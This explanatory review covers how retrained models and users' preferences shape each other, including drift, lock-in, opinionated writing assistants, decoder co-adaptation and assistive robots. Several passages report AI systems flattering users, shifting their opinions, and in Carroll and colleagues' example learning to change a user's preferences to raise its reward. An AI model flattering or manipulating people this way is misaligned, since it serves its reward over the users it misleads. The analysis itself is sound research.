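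The case is weaker evidence about feedback loops. It involved a single update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, so nobody saw whether further retraining would have made the flattery grow, level off or oscillate. The company's account also does not show that users' tastes had changed. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes, so how much the signal contributed is unknown. Demonstrating a loop would require ratings of several successive versions, each trained on ratings of the one before, and of a version that stayed the same throughout.

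## When people's preferences move towards the model

So far, retraining has changed people's options but not their preferences. Preference drift is a change in a person's preferences caused by exposure to a model's outputs. When it occurs, the model learns from people's choices while their preferences move towards its outputs. This can lead to lock-in, where people and the model converge to one of several possible outcomes. An early advantage determines which one, and the outcome then reinforces itself.

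### Choosing, retraining and drifting

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model this loop. Each output has a list of features, such as how much a picture looks like a cat or an aeroplane. The person gives each feature a weight, and an output's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. Each round has three steps:

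1. The model produces several candidates and the person picks one. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to exp(k × its reward), where k is the sharpness of choice. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry rule.
2. Developers retrain the model on the chosen outputs. They may mix in reference data, a fixed collection from outside the loop, such as real photographs.
3. The person's weights move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

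If s is the share of the training data that comes from people's choices, the model's update is:

new share of an item = (1 − s) × its share of the reference data + s × its current share × its advantage

An item's advantage is the number of candidates multiplied by the item's average chance of being picked. With many candidates, the advantage becomes the item's exp(k × reward) divided by the average of exp(k × reward) over everything the model currently produces. If there is no reference data, the share of an item with an advantage of 1.1 grows by a tenth each round.

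The person's update is:

new weights = (1 − a) × old weights + a × average features of the new model's outputs

Here a is the person's learning rate. At a = 0 their preferences never change, and at a = 1 they exactly match the mixture that the model currently produces.

Wei and colleagues proved that without reference data, every item can be an endpoint. If the model produces only cats and the person's weights match the features of a cat, the person can choose only cats, the retrained model produces only cats, and the person's weights don't change. The same holds for anything else the model can produce. Each of these models is performatively stable, since retraining returns the same model.

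They also proved that a pair starting close enough to one of these endpoints will converge to it if no other item has the same features. If two items have the same features, the person can't tell them apart, and any mixture of the two is also a fixed point.

### The person's speed can decide the winner

Suppose there are only two items, A and B, with no features in common. The person's weights are 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B, so they slightly prefer A. The model produces A 45% of the time. Choice sharpness is 1, there are many candidates, and there is no reference data.

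Each round multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(weight on A − weight on B). In the first round this is exp(0.04), or about 1.04, which raises A's share from 45% to 46%. The person's weights then move towards the new model. The table compares a person who moves halfway each round with one who moves 5% of the way:

| Round | A's share, a = 0.5 | Weight on A, a = 0.5 | A's share, a = 0.05 | Weight on A, a = 0.05 |
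|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 0.520 | 45.0% | 0.520 |
| 1 | 46.0% | 0.490 | 46.0% | 0.517 |
| 2 | 45.5% | 0.472 | 46.8% | 0.515 |
| 3 | 44.1% | 0.457 | 47.6% | 0.513 |
| 4 | 42.0% | 0.439 | 48.2% | 0.511 |
| 8 | 23.7% | 0.289 | 50.1% | 0.508 |
| 12 | 2.7% | 0.070 | 51.7% | 0.509 |

The fast person prefers A only in the first round. By the end of that round, the model has moved one percentage point towards A, but the person has moved three points towards the model and now prefers B. From the second round on, the person's choices push the model further towards B, and the model pulls the person's weights the same way.

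The slow person's preference for A also weakens at first, but it lasts long enough to bring the model past 50% in round 8. Exposure to the model then strengthens the preference, and A passes 90% in round 36.

The person's first preference survives if the learning rate is below about 6.6% a round, and the model's first habit survives if the rate is higher. This resembles the lending example, in which whichever party updates slowly can lead, although here neither party is planning.

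The outcome depends on how fast the person moves relative to the model. If choice sharpness were 5, the first round would bring the model almost to 50%, and A would win even if the person moved halfway towards the model each round. The outcome also depends on the retraining schedule, because the person's learning rate, a, is measured per round. Someone whose tastes move 5% of the way towards the model each month has a learning rate of 5% if developers retrain monthly and 46% if they retrain yearly. If each retraining moves the model by the same rule, that person ends up with A under monthly retraining and B under yearly retraining.

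Wei and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't settle cases like this one. Its guarantee for A applies only if the model produces A more than 87.5% of the time at the start and the person's weight on A is at least about 0.82. Between the guaranteed regions, the outcome has to be calculated.

### Reference data can remove the dependence on history

Reference data pull the model back towards the same mixture every round. Wei and colleagues proved that with enough of them, the pair converges to a single outcome from any start. Their condition is:

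s × [2e²ᵏ(2 + e²ᵏ) + 4ke⁴ᵏ] < 1

The first term in the brackets limits how strongly a change in the model affects the next model, and the second limits the effect of a change in preferences. As with the small-gain condition, the proof shows that any two runs with different starting points get closer each round.

The condition is very conservative. At a sharpness of 1, the bracket is about 357, so people's choices could supply at most 0.28% of the training data, and the rest would have to be reference data. In the two-item case, with a reference mixture of half A and half B, one third reference data is enough. Near the balanced point, each retraining multiplies a small excess of A in both the model and the weights by s × (1 + k/2). At k = 1, this factor is below 1 if s is below two thirds, and the balanced point is then the only fixed point.

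Reaching the same outcome from any start also means that the person's first preference has no lasting effect. With half reference data, someone who begins with a weight of 0.9 on A ends at 0.5, as does someone who begins at 0.1. Reference data protect variety without preserving what the person originally wanted.

### Pictures of aeroplanes and articles about sport

To test the theory, Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model produced 10,000 images, a simulated user selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those 5,000. Sharpness was 5, and the user's preferences moved 1% of the way towards the model each round.

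When the simulated user started out preferring aeroplanes and there were no reference data, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real photographs in each training set, the classes stayed close to equal whichever of the two the user preferred at first. With 50%, aeroplanes levelled off at around half of the output.

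A second type of image model moved more slowly, reaching 58% to 59% aeroplanes by round 10 in each of three runs. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the images becoming blurrier with each retraining, which made the classes harder for the software to recognise. In a test on news articles, the small language model GPT-2 went from four topics to over 90% sport in ten rounds.

Developers can also choose which reference data to collect. Wei and colleagues set a target of at least 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks, which they treated as expensive to collect. Their algorithm filled a third of the training data with a mixture almost entirely of those four classes. After 20 rounds, each had a share of at least 8.4%. When an equal mixture of all ten classes filled half the data instead, the four classes had shares between 5.9% and 7.7%. Increasing the equal mixture to 80% of the data met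 the target, but cost about one and a half times as much as the designed mixture. The method was less successful with text, where world news reached 14% against a target of 15%.

These experiments, which used a simulated user and no human participants, give more evidence about retraining than about drift. At a drift rate of 1% a round, the user's weights still got 82% of their value from the starting weights after 20 rounds, so the model was mostly adapting to fixed tastes. At 30%, the user's weights first became more even, which slowed the takeover by aeroplanes but didn't prevent it. The user also started with all the weight on one class, so the runs didn't include a close contest like the one between A and B, in which drift reverses a preference.

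### Do people's judgements follow a model?

The third step of the model, in which people move towards whatever they see, needs to be tested on people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first measured a small bias in human judgement. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

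The network amplified the error because the answers were noisy. When a fault in the labels is the most reliable pattern available, a network can reduce its errors by relying on it. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on labels that were 53% sad but otherwise random. It then classified every array as sad. When the labels had the same small bias but were almost perfectly accurate, the network's bias stayed at 3%.

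Another 50 people then judged 300 arrays each, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. Their first answers went from 50% sad before they saw any of the network's answers to 61% in the last block of trials, about three-quarters of the way to the network's rate. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no detectable shift. People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person reached 55%, so both the answers and the label contributed.

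In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. One algorithm overstated the figure by 25 points on average. After 30 trials with it, people's estimates had shifted by about 2 points, or 8% of the algorithm's bias. The drift rate therefore varied widely between tasks, so an engineer couldn't apply a value of *a* from one experiment elsewhere. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

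A third experiment used the popular image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced white men 85% of the time when prompted for pictures of a financial manager. People chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after viewing such images for 1.5 seconds each. They chose white men 32% of the time before and 38% after, while a comparison group that viewed abstract patterns went from 28% to 27%.

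These experiments covered two steps: people's errors changed a network, and the network changed other people's judgments. The researchers never retrained the network on the people it had influenced, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would keep growing. How long people stay biased is also unknown. The tasks with dots and faces had correct answers, so someone who trusts an algorithm trained for the task may reasonably adjust to it, which is different from a change in what they want.

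### Writing assistants and opinions

Opinions are closer to preferences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

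People who wrote with an assistant favourable to social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. In a later survey, 45% of them said it was good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved the average answer by 0.22 standard deviations (d = 0.22). If opinions were normally distributed, this shift would put the average person in the favourable group above about 59% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved the average answer 0.19 standard deviations the other way.

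Laziness explains only part of the change in what people wrote. People who finished quickly followed the assistant most, but those who spent four to six minutes on their posts also moved towards its position. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

The researchers didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed them to it. Since participants were randomly assigned, the difference between groups is still good evidence that the assistant caused the shift, but nobody can tell which individuals changed their minds. The bias was deliberately strong, many people have no fixed view on the topic, and the survey came soon after the writing.

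The effect has since appeared with more divisive subjects. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) found that people's attitudes moved towards an AI writing assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift.

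People can also come to prefer the model itself. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and made them trust and prefer the model more. If developers train on users' ratings, a shift like this would reward the model for its effect on the people rating it.

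### Can a whole population lock in?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that chatbots and their users could together become confident in false beliefs. In their mathematical model, each user repeatedly measures an unknown quantity with random error and tells a language model what they believe. The language model combines these beliefs and sends the result to every user.

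The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. The model's report already includes a user's own measurements, but the user treats it as independent and becomes more confident. The model then learns from that confidence and passes it on. Whether this feeds on itself depends on a single product:

number of users × the model's trust in each user × each user's trust in the model

Beliefs converge to the truth if the product is below 1, and almost surely don't if it is above 1. With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. The weight of an early error then grows by 21% on each trip around the loop, reaching about 45 times its original value after 20 trips. New measurements accumulate too slowly to correct the error.

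Lock-in looks almost inevitable in Qiu and colleagues' model because a hundred users need only slight trust to pass the threshold. They acknowledge, though, that people usually give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and any information the language model has independently of its users.

A text-based simulation of the same loop used 100 language-model agents, each with an opinion on a topic from an online debate forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", another language model that summarised their views. On all four topics tested, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. This shows how such models behave when told to consult one another without new evidence, and people might respond differently.

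Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the feedback loop between users and models narrows people's ideas, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn down when a model trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

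Variety in those subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, though, the trend turned down at all three version changes the researchers could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six analyses pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant, and the one using the main measure was not (P = 0.07).

Even a clear drop would have several explanations. A new version differs from the old one in ability, style and training data, and people may bring it different tasks. The messages also record what people typed to a chatbot, which may not be what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily. To test the loop, such an experiment would need one group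 of people whose model keeps learning from them and another whose model learns only from people who haven't used it.

### When moving towards the machine helps

People sometimes learn something worth keeping from a model. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) gave 1,155 people a puzzle in which they earned points by choosing ten moves through a network. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach moves worth 400 points each. People rarely found it because they tend to avoid losses, but a machine learned it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

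The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines. Each later player could see the scores of players in the previous generation, choose one player and copy their moves before playing alone.

In 14 of the 15 all-human populations, nobody found the best strategy. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people used it in every generation, including generations that had never met a machine. In the other six, it spread at first and then died out. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of people described the strategy in their own words, so they weren't only copying moves.

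The main difference from Wei and colleagues' model is that these players had a reason to change. They could see that one strategy earned more, and 87% chose to learn from the highest scorer available. In Wei and colleagues' equations, people move towards the model's outputs just because they see them, whether the outputs are good or bad. Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm also improved people's estimates, so the size of a shift is weak evidence of whether it helped people.

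The comparison is limited because the machines never learned from the people, so there was no feedback loop. The points also gave everyone the same definition of success, and no such score exists for opinions about the death penalty or preferences in writing style.

### Which preferences should count?

Without a score, whether people like an outcome is an unreliable test of it if their preferences have drifted. In the two-item example, a model that always produces A gets a reward of 0.52 under the original weights, and one that always produces B gets 0.48. Under the fast person's final weights, always producing B gets a reward of 1, while under the slow person's, always producing A does. Both people would report full satisfaction in a survey at the end, as would the keyword user who came to find sentences tedious.

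*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers choose one set of preferences and optimise for it. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who doesn't want them at first, but seeing them makes him want more. The first exposure scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences.

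Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as they arrive, much as recommender systems count clicks. Over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert Bob, because the later ratings outweigh the first. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to manipulate people, since changing Bob is one way to raise the total.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences prevents this. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developers measured his preferences, the system would keep supplying those theories and discourage him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

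They compared eight definitions of a good outcome, including these two, and found faults in all of them. Some reward harmful influence, and others are so cautious that the best policy in many situations is to do nothing. In the two-item example, a cautious developer could keep the model at 52% A and 48% B, the only mixture that leaves the person's weights where they are. But then the model couldn't get better at giving the person what they like, which was the reason for collecting their choices.

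More mathematics won't necessarily help distinguish harmful influence from welcome influence, because the same equations can describe both, as Carroll and colleagues point out. If the story about Bob were about learning to enjoy exercise, many people would side with the later Bob.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should judge how people's preferences change over time instead of targeting the preferences they hold at one moment. They say the change should be coherent, have the person's approval on reflection, rest on sound information, stay within limits on manipulation and leave the person more able to act.

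Carroll and colleagues argue, in part, that there may be no untouched original preference to protect. People judge a medical treatment differently when a doctor describes it by its survival rate rather than its death rate, and they often value an option more after choosing it. Asking people to compare two answers may therefore help create the preference it is meant to measure. People also want things at several levels. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Her longer-term goal may still be the same even though her immediate want has changed.

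Kanwal and Tran's criteria can distinguish some of the cases above. The players who learned to accept early losses could check the scores, and many could explain what they had learned. Most people who used an opinionated writing assistant thought its suggestions were balanced, so they couldn't allow for its influence. But the proposal is a framework with no experiments, and its criteria can conflict. For example, a person may, on reflection, approve of a change that was based on poor information. The influence may also have altered the standards they use to judge the change.

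The same question arises for whoever selects the reference data. In the two-item example with half reference data, changing the reference mixture from 50% A to 60% A moves the final outcome from 50% to about 67%, whatever the person wanted at the start. Wei and colleagues note that their method could filter out particular content as easily as preserve it, and say that the choice of what to preserve should be transparent.

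## Dividing the work of adapting between person and model

One way to spare people the work of adapting is to give most of it to the model. The usual argument is that computers can update a model easily, that people learn slowly and get tired, and that the goal belongs to the person. In the shared-error example, the model would have a much higher learning rate than the person, so it would make most of the correction.

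### Is the model's learning cheap and the person's slow?

Adapting the model often takes little computation, but the data usually come from a person. The muscle-cursor decoder needed about 20 seconds of someone's effort for each update. If a round of preference learning uses 1,000 comparisons and each takes a minute, the judges spend almost 17 hours in total.

People can also adapt quickly. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Participants had up to 25 minutes and made at least ten attempts. Some used DALL-E 2 and others its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. The DALL-E 3 group got closer to the target. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of that improvement.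 The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model, which they learned to do by trial and error within a single session.

A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts out of sight, typically by adding detail. The rewriting erased 58% of the improvement. It followed a general recipe and didn't learn from individual users, so a better assistant may still be possible. But the result shows that automating the person's side of the work can make the outcome worse.

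Learning to suit an algorithm can be tiring, though. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's judgements fit the assumptions of the algorithm that would learn from them. In one of their example tasks, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. People compare short clips of its driving. Most algorithms assume people prefer the clip with more points, but some assume they prefer the clip with better decisions.

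The two rules can rank the same pair of clips differently. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. In one clip the vehicle drives three moves towards it and scores −3. In the other it drives three moves away, collects two coins and scores −1. The second clip scores higher, but it lowers the best total the vehicle can still reach from 40 to 36. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule would misinterpret the person's choice.

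Training people to follow a rule brought their choices close to it. In a follow-up experiment, training in one rule didn't carry over to a new task, and the researchers suspect that applying the rule there was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question required less of people, but the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings.

### The best fixed decoder

People need something stable to learn, which is an argument against having the model do most of the adapting. Practice is less useful if the same muscle contraction has a different effect every minute. Slowing the model down helps only up to a point because, as Merel and colleagues explain, a decoder that waits for enough data to filter out noise can lag so far behind that the person is already trying something else.

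Their theorem suggests that keeping the decoder fixed during use could avoid this tradeoff. Under its assumptions, adaptation by both sides can't do better than the best fixed decoder combined with a person who learns it as well as possible.

The proof treats the person and the decoder as two parts of one optimisation problem. Let A be the person's way of turning intentions into signals, D the decoder, and E(A, D) the resulting tracking error plus a penalty on signal strength. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to send infinitely strong signals that drown out the noise. The argument then has three steps:

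1. When both sides adapt, the person improves A for the current D, the software improves D for the current A, and so on. Wherever this process ends, it ends at some pair (A, D).
2. Of all the pairs that the person could learn and the device could use, one has the lowest E. Call it (A\*, D\*). No process of adaptation can end below this minimum.
3. Engineers can calculate D\* in advance and install it. A person who then learns the best response to D\* reaches the same minimum, and the decoder never has to change.

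Mutual adaptation may not even reach the minimum. For example, the user who settled on typing keywords took two minutes per task. If the assistant had stayed fixed on full sentences, the user would have taken one minute after relearning.

Merel and colleagues tested a decoder calculated this way on four people. They tracked each person's movements with a camera and converted them into six noisy artificial brain signals. People naturally moved both hands sideways to move a cursor sideways, but the researchers made the signals for that movement noisier than those for other movements, such as raising and lowering the hands. People generally hit more targets with the calculated decoder than with one fitted to their natural movements. The main exception came when two people's natural movements already used a clean signal.

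The experiment shows that people can learn an unnatural but efficient decoder in a few minutes. It doesn't test the theorem's main claim, because neither decoder adapted during use.

The theorem also covers only the best possible final result, not the time or effort needed to reach it. With a fixed decoder, the person must do all the adjusting during use. Someone who needs to control a wheelchair tomorrow might prefer an adaptive decoder that works tolerably right away to a fixed one that works perfectly after a month of practice.

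Engineers may not know the best decoder, because calculating it requires knowing how noisy each signal is, what the person is trying to achieve and which strategies the person can learn. Merel and colleagues point out that adaptive methods depend on similar assumptions, usually without stating them. But unlike a fixed decoder, an adaptive one can correct some mistaken assumptions with data from actual use.

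The best decoder can also change. Suppose two electrodes each record the movement a person intends plus independent noise, with a variance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give the cursor a noise variance of 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4, or 0.8. If the first electrode works loose and its noise variance rises to 9, the same weights give the cursor a noise variance of 5.9. The person can't fix this by practising, because they control the signal, not the noise. Refitting the weights would reduce the variance to 2.8.

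### When behaviour is the wrong signal

Another objection is that a model can adapt faithfully to people's behaviour and still miss what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people whose choices have a reflective part, which determines whether they start something, and an impulsive part, which determines how long it lasts.

In one of Shirali's examples, someone opens a music app at work to hear calm music. The listener is also a fan of a singer, X, whose songs are engaging but distracting, and keeps the app on longer when X is playing. An app that maximises listening time may therefore recommend X, even though the listener would rather have calm music.

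Shirali treats this as a Stackelberg game in which users lead. Each type of user commits to how often they will accept each kind of recommendation, and the algorithm responds with the recommendations that maximise expected engagement. At first, the algorithm can't identify a user's type. The difficult case for a user is when so many others want a different kind of recommendation that the algorithm will start with that kind whatever the user commits to.

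Suppose each recommendation of calm music is worth 1 to the listener and each recommendation of X is worth 0.8. There are two simple policies:

- **Always accept X.** The app keeps recommending X, and the listener gets 0.8 each time.
- **Refuse X.** The listener gets nothing from the first recommendation, but the refusal identifies them as someone who wants calm music. The app recommends calm music from then on, and the listener gets 1 each time.

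After n recommendations, a person who accepts has earned 0.8n and a person who refuses has earned n − 1. The totals are equal at n = 5, so refusing is better only for someone who looks more than five recommendations ahead.

Shirali expresses foresight as a discount factor γ, which is how much the next reward counts relative to the current one. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.9 means looking about ten steps ahead. Refusing is better if γ × 1/(1 − γ) is greater than 0.8/(1 − γ), which requires γ to be above 0.8. In general:

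critical horizon = value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting one)

Here the critical horizon is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. A listener with a shorter horizon always accepts X, so the app gets the behaviour that suits it, even though the listener is formally the leader. After 100 recommendations this listener has earned 80, while one who refused X at the start has earned 99. If X were worth 0.95, the critical horizon would be 20, but the listener would also lose less by accepting it.

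An extra button can reduce the burden. Suppose clicking "not interested" takes 0.1 in effort, and X holds the listener's attention twice as long as calm music does. The listener can click when X appears but still accept it almost half the time. Accepting it more often would defeat the purpose, because the app would still gain more listening time from X than from calm music. The first recommendation is then worth about 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.3, instead of nothing, and the click identifies the listener just as a refusal did. The critical horizon falls to (1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.8), or 3.5. A signal that took 0.4 in effort would bring no benefit.

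The burden can disappear if enough users share the listener's taste. The app then predicts that users will reject X often enough for it to recommend calm music from the start. People with unusual tastes therefore have the most work to do.

Shirali's results are theoretical and assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows each type's policy. But they include a cost that the formula for adaptive burden leaves out. The listener in this example has to plan ahead and give something up, even though the app does all the updating.

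### Simultaneous, alternating and slow updates

Who should adapt therefore depends partly on when each side updates and what the model assumes about the person. The main schemes ask different things of people:

| Scheme | What the person has to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both update at once | Keep adjusting to a model that is also changing | The pair overcorrects, or learns habits that work only with each other |
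| They take turns | Practise with each frozen version, then relearn when it changes | The pair settles on a poor convention |
| The model updates slowly | Do most of the early learning, then make small adjustments | A bad starting model stays bad for a long time |
| The model allows for the person's learning | Learn roughly as the model expects | Wrong assumptions about the person can be worse than no help |

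Taking turns to adapt gives the person a stable model to practise with and gives the developers data from someone who has finished adjusting. But if each version takes three days to learn and the pair goes through five versions, the person spends 15 days practising, partly on habits that the next version makes useless.

In *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, Merel, Fox and colleagues simulated a person and a decoder that took turns adapting to each other in a task where a cursor followed a moving target. On each turn, one found its best response while the other stayed fixed. The error fell quickly and then levelled off at a value that depended on the person's initial strategy. The end point is a Nash equilibrium, and there may be more than one.

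The same researchers tried a decoder that looked one step ahead, predicting how the person would respond to its next update and adjusting the update accordingly. This could speed up improvement, especially when the simulated person expected the decoder to change and was willing to follow it. Looking several steps ahead was no better than looking one ahead, and was sometimes worse than not looking ahead at all. The decoder's predictions were approximate, and each further step relied on the one before.

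A model that adapts slowly spares the person some of the relearning because each change is small. In the muscle-cursor trials, smaller decoder steps worked better. But the person still has to cope with the first version, which usually fits them worst. A company that updates its model slowly enough can also end up steering its users.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. For example, a partner might cooperate only with someone who has always chosen one particular action. A learner that has to experiment to find that action could permanently lose the partner's cooperation on its first try. A model that adapts to people therefore has to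 assume something about how they adapt.

### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can assist people who are still learning what they like. Many assistants are designed as if people already know this and only occasionally choose something else by mistake. In each round of the paper's model, a person asks for one of several options, a robot decides which option to provide, and the person finds out how good it was. The robot sees what the person asks for but never finds out how good the option was.

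Suppose someone's usual lunch satisfies them half the time, and a new dish would satisfy them 70% of the time. The new dish has a 30% chance of disappointing them on the first try, and if it does, they go back to the usual one. A robot that provides whatever they have requested most often can then settle on the usual lunch too, and neither finds out that the new dish is better. A robot that takes the person's learning into account would occasionally serve the new dish again and watch whether their requests changed.

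Chan and colleagues proved that this kind of help can work in the long run if the person most often asks for the option that has been best on average so far. The robot provides the most requested option, except in scheduled rounds when it tries each alternative. These trials never stop but become rarer, so the pair eventually chooses the best option almost every time.

They also trained robots to help simulated people make 50 choices among four options, each of which paid either 0 or 1. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward, compared with the person choosing alone:

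| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model of their learning | Robot assumes they know the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same again after a win, something else after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that could plausibly be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
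| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that people know what they want, it did worse than giving no help in four of the five cases. With the right model, it helped everyone except the person who was already choosing almost perfectly. It could have avoided that loss by granting every request, but its training was only approximate, so it did not learn to do this.

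A robot that accounts for a person's learning can still make them worse off if it assumes the wrong learning strategy. Someone who mostly chose the best option so far benefited only when the robot assumed that strategy, and every other assumption made them worse off. Assuming that strategy was a fairly safe default, though, because it helped all four of the imperfect learners.

The person who repeated a choice after a win and switched after every loss chose badly alone but formed one of the best teams with the robot. Each request revealed whether the last option had won, so the robot could keep careful records itself. With the robot's help, this person finished 3.5 points short of always choosing the best option, nearly matching the best strategy without a robot, which finished 3.2 points short. People may therefore benefit most from learning to give clear feedback, which could take less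 effort than learning to choose well.

When the person and robot instead took turns choosing, the robot helped less reliably. It had to make some early choices before it knew much, and the person still got some late ones wrong. These results all come from simulated people, and Chan and colleagues say robots like these would need better models of how real people learn.

### A teammate trained on partners who adapt

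A model can also practise with simulated partners who adapt before it meets any people. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, did this with a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Two players have to prepare the same dish, each supplying one ingredient, without discussing which recipe to make. Training has three stages, and the partners from one stage stay frozen during the next:

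1. The researchers create simple players that don't adapt to a partner.
2. They train a second group to work with these players. The second group learns to wait, see which recipe the partner has chosen and follow.
3. They train the final agent to work with the second group. It learns that its partners tend to wait, so it commits to a recipe early.

The final agent succeeded in 90% of games with eight adaptive partners it had never played with before, compared with 57.5% for the next-best method. Agents trained by other methods kept switching between recipes as their partners adapted to them.

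A fuller version of the work, *NestRL* (2026), explains why the researchers didn't let two agents learn together. Agents trained that way succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 18.75% of games with new ones. They often failed even with partners that had learned to make the same dish, which suggests that each pair had developed private signals. Frozen partners can't develop new signals along with the learner. Training five existing kinds of agent with the nested method raised their success rates with new adaptive partners from 35–56% to 68–92%.

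The researchers also had 25 people play ten games with the nested agent and ten with a strong earlier agent. The teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with the nested agent and 52.0% with the earlier one (P = 0.024). The success rate tended to rise over each round of five games with the nested agent but stayed flat with the earlier one. People also felt less rushed with the nested agent.

Although the agent was built for mutual adaptation, its simulated partners did much of the adapting. It committed to a recipe first in about 80% of games, and in 84% of those its partner then took up the same recipe. Leading saves the partner from guessing and does no harm when all the recipes are equally good. But if a person had a favourite, an agent that always moved first would often choose for them.

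When some partners could make only certain dishes, the agent learned to be more cautious. It picked up one ingredient, waited to see how the partner reacted, and often switched if the partner couldn't use it. A similar pause might let people show which dish they would rather make, but Biswas and colleagues leave hidden preferences to future work.
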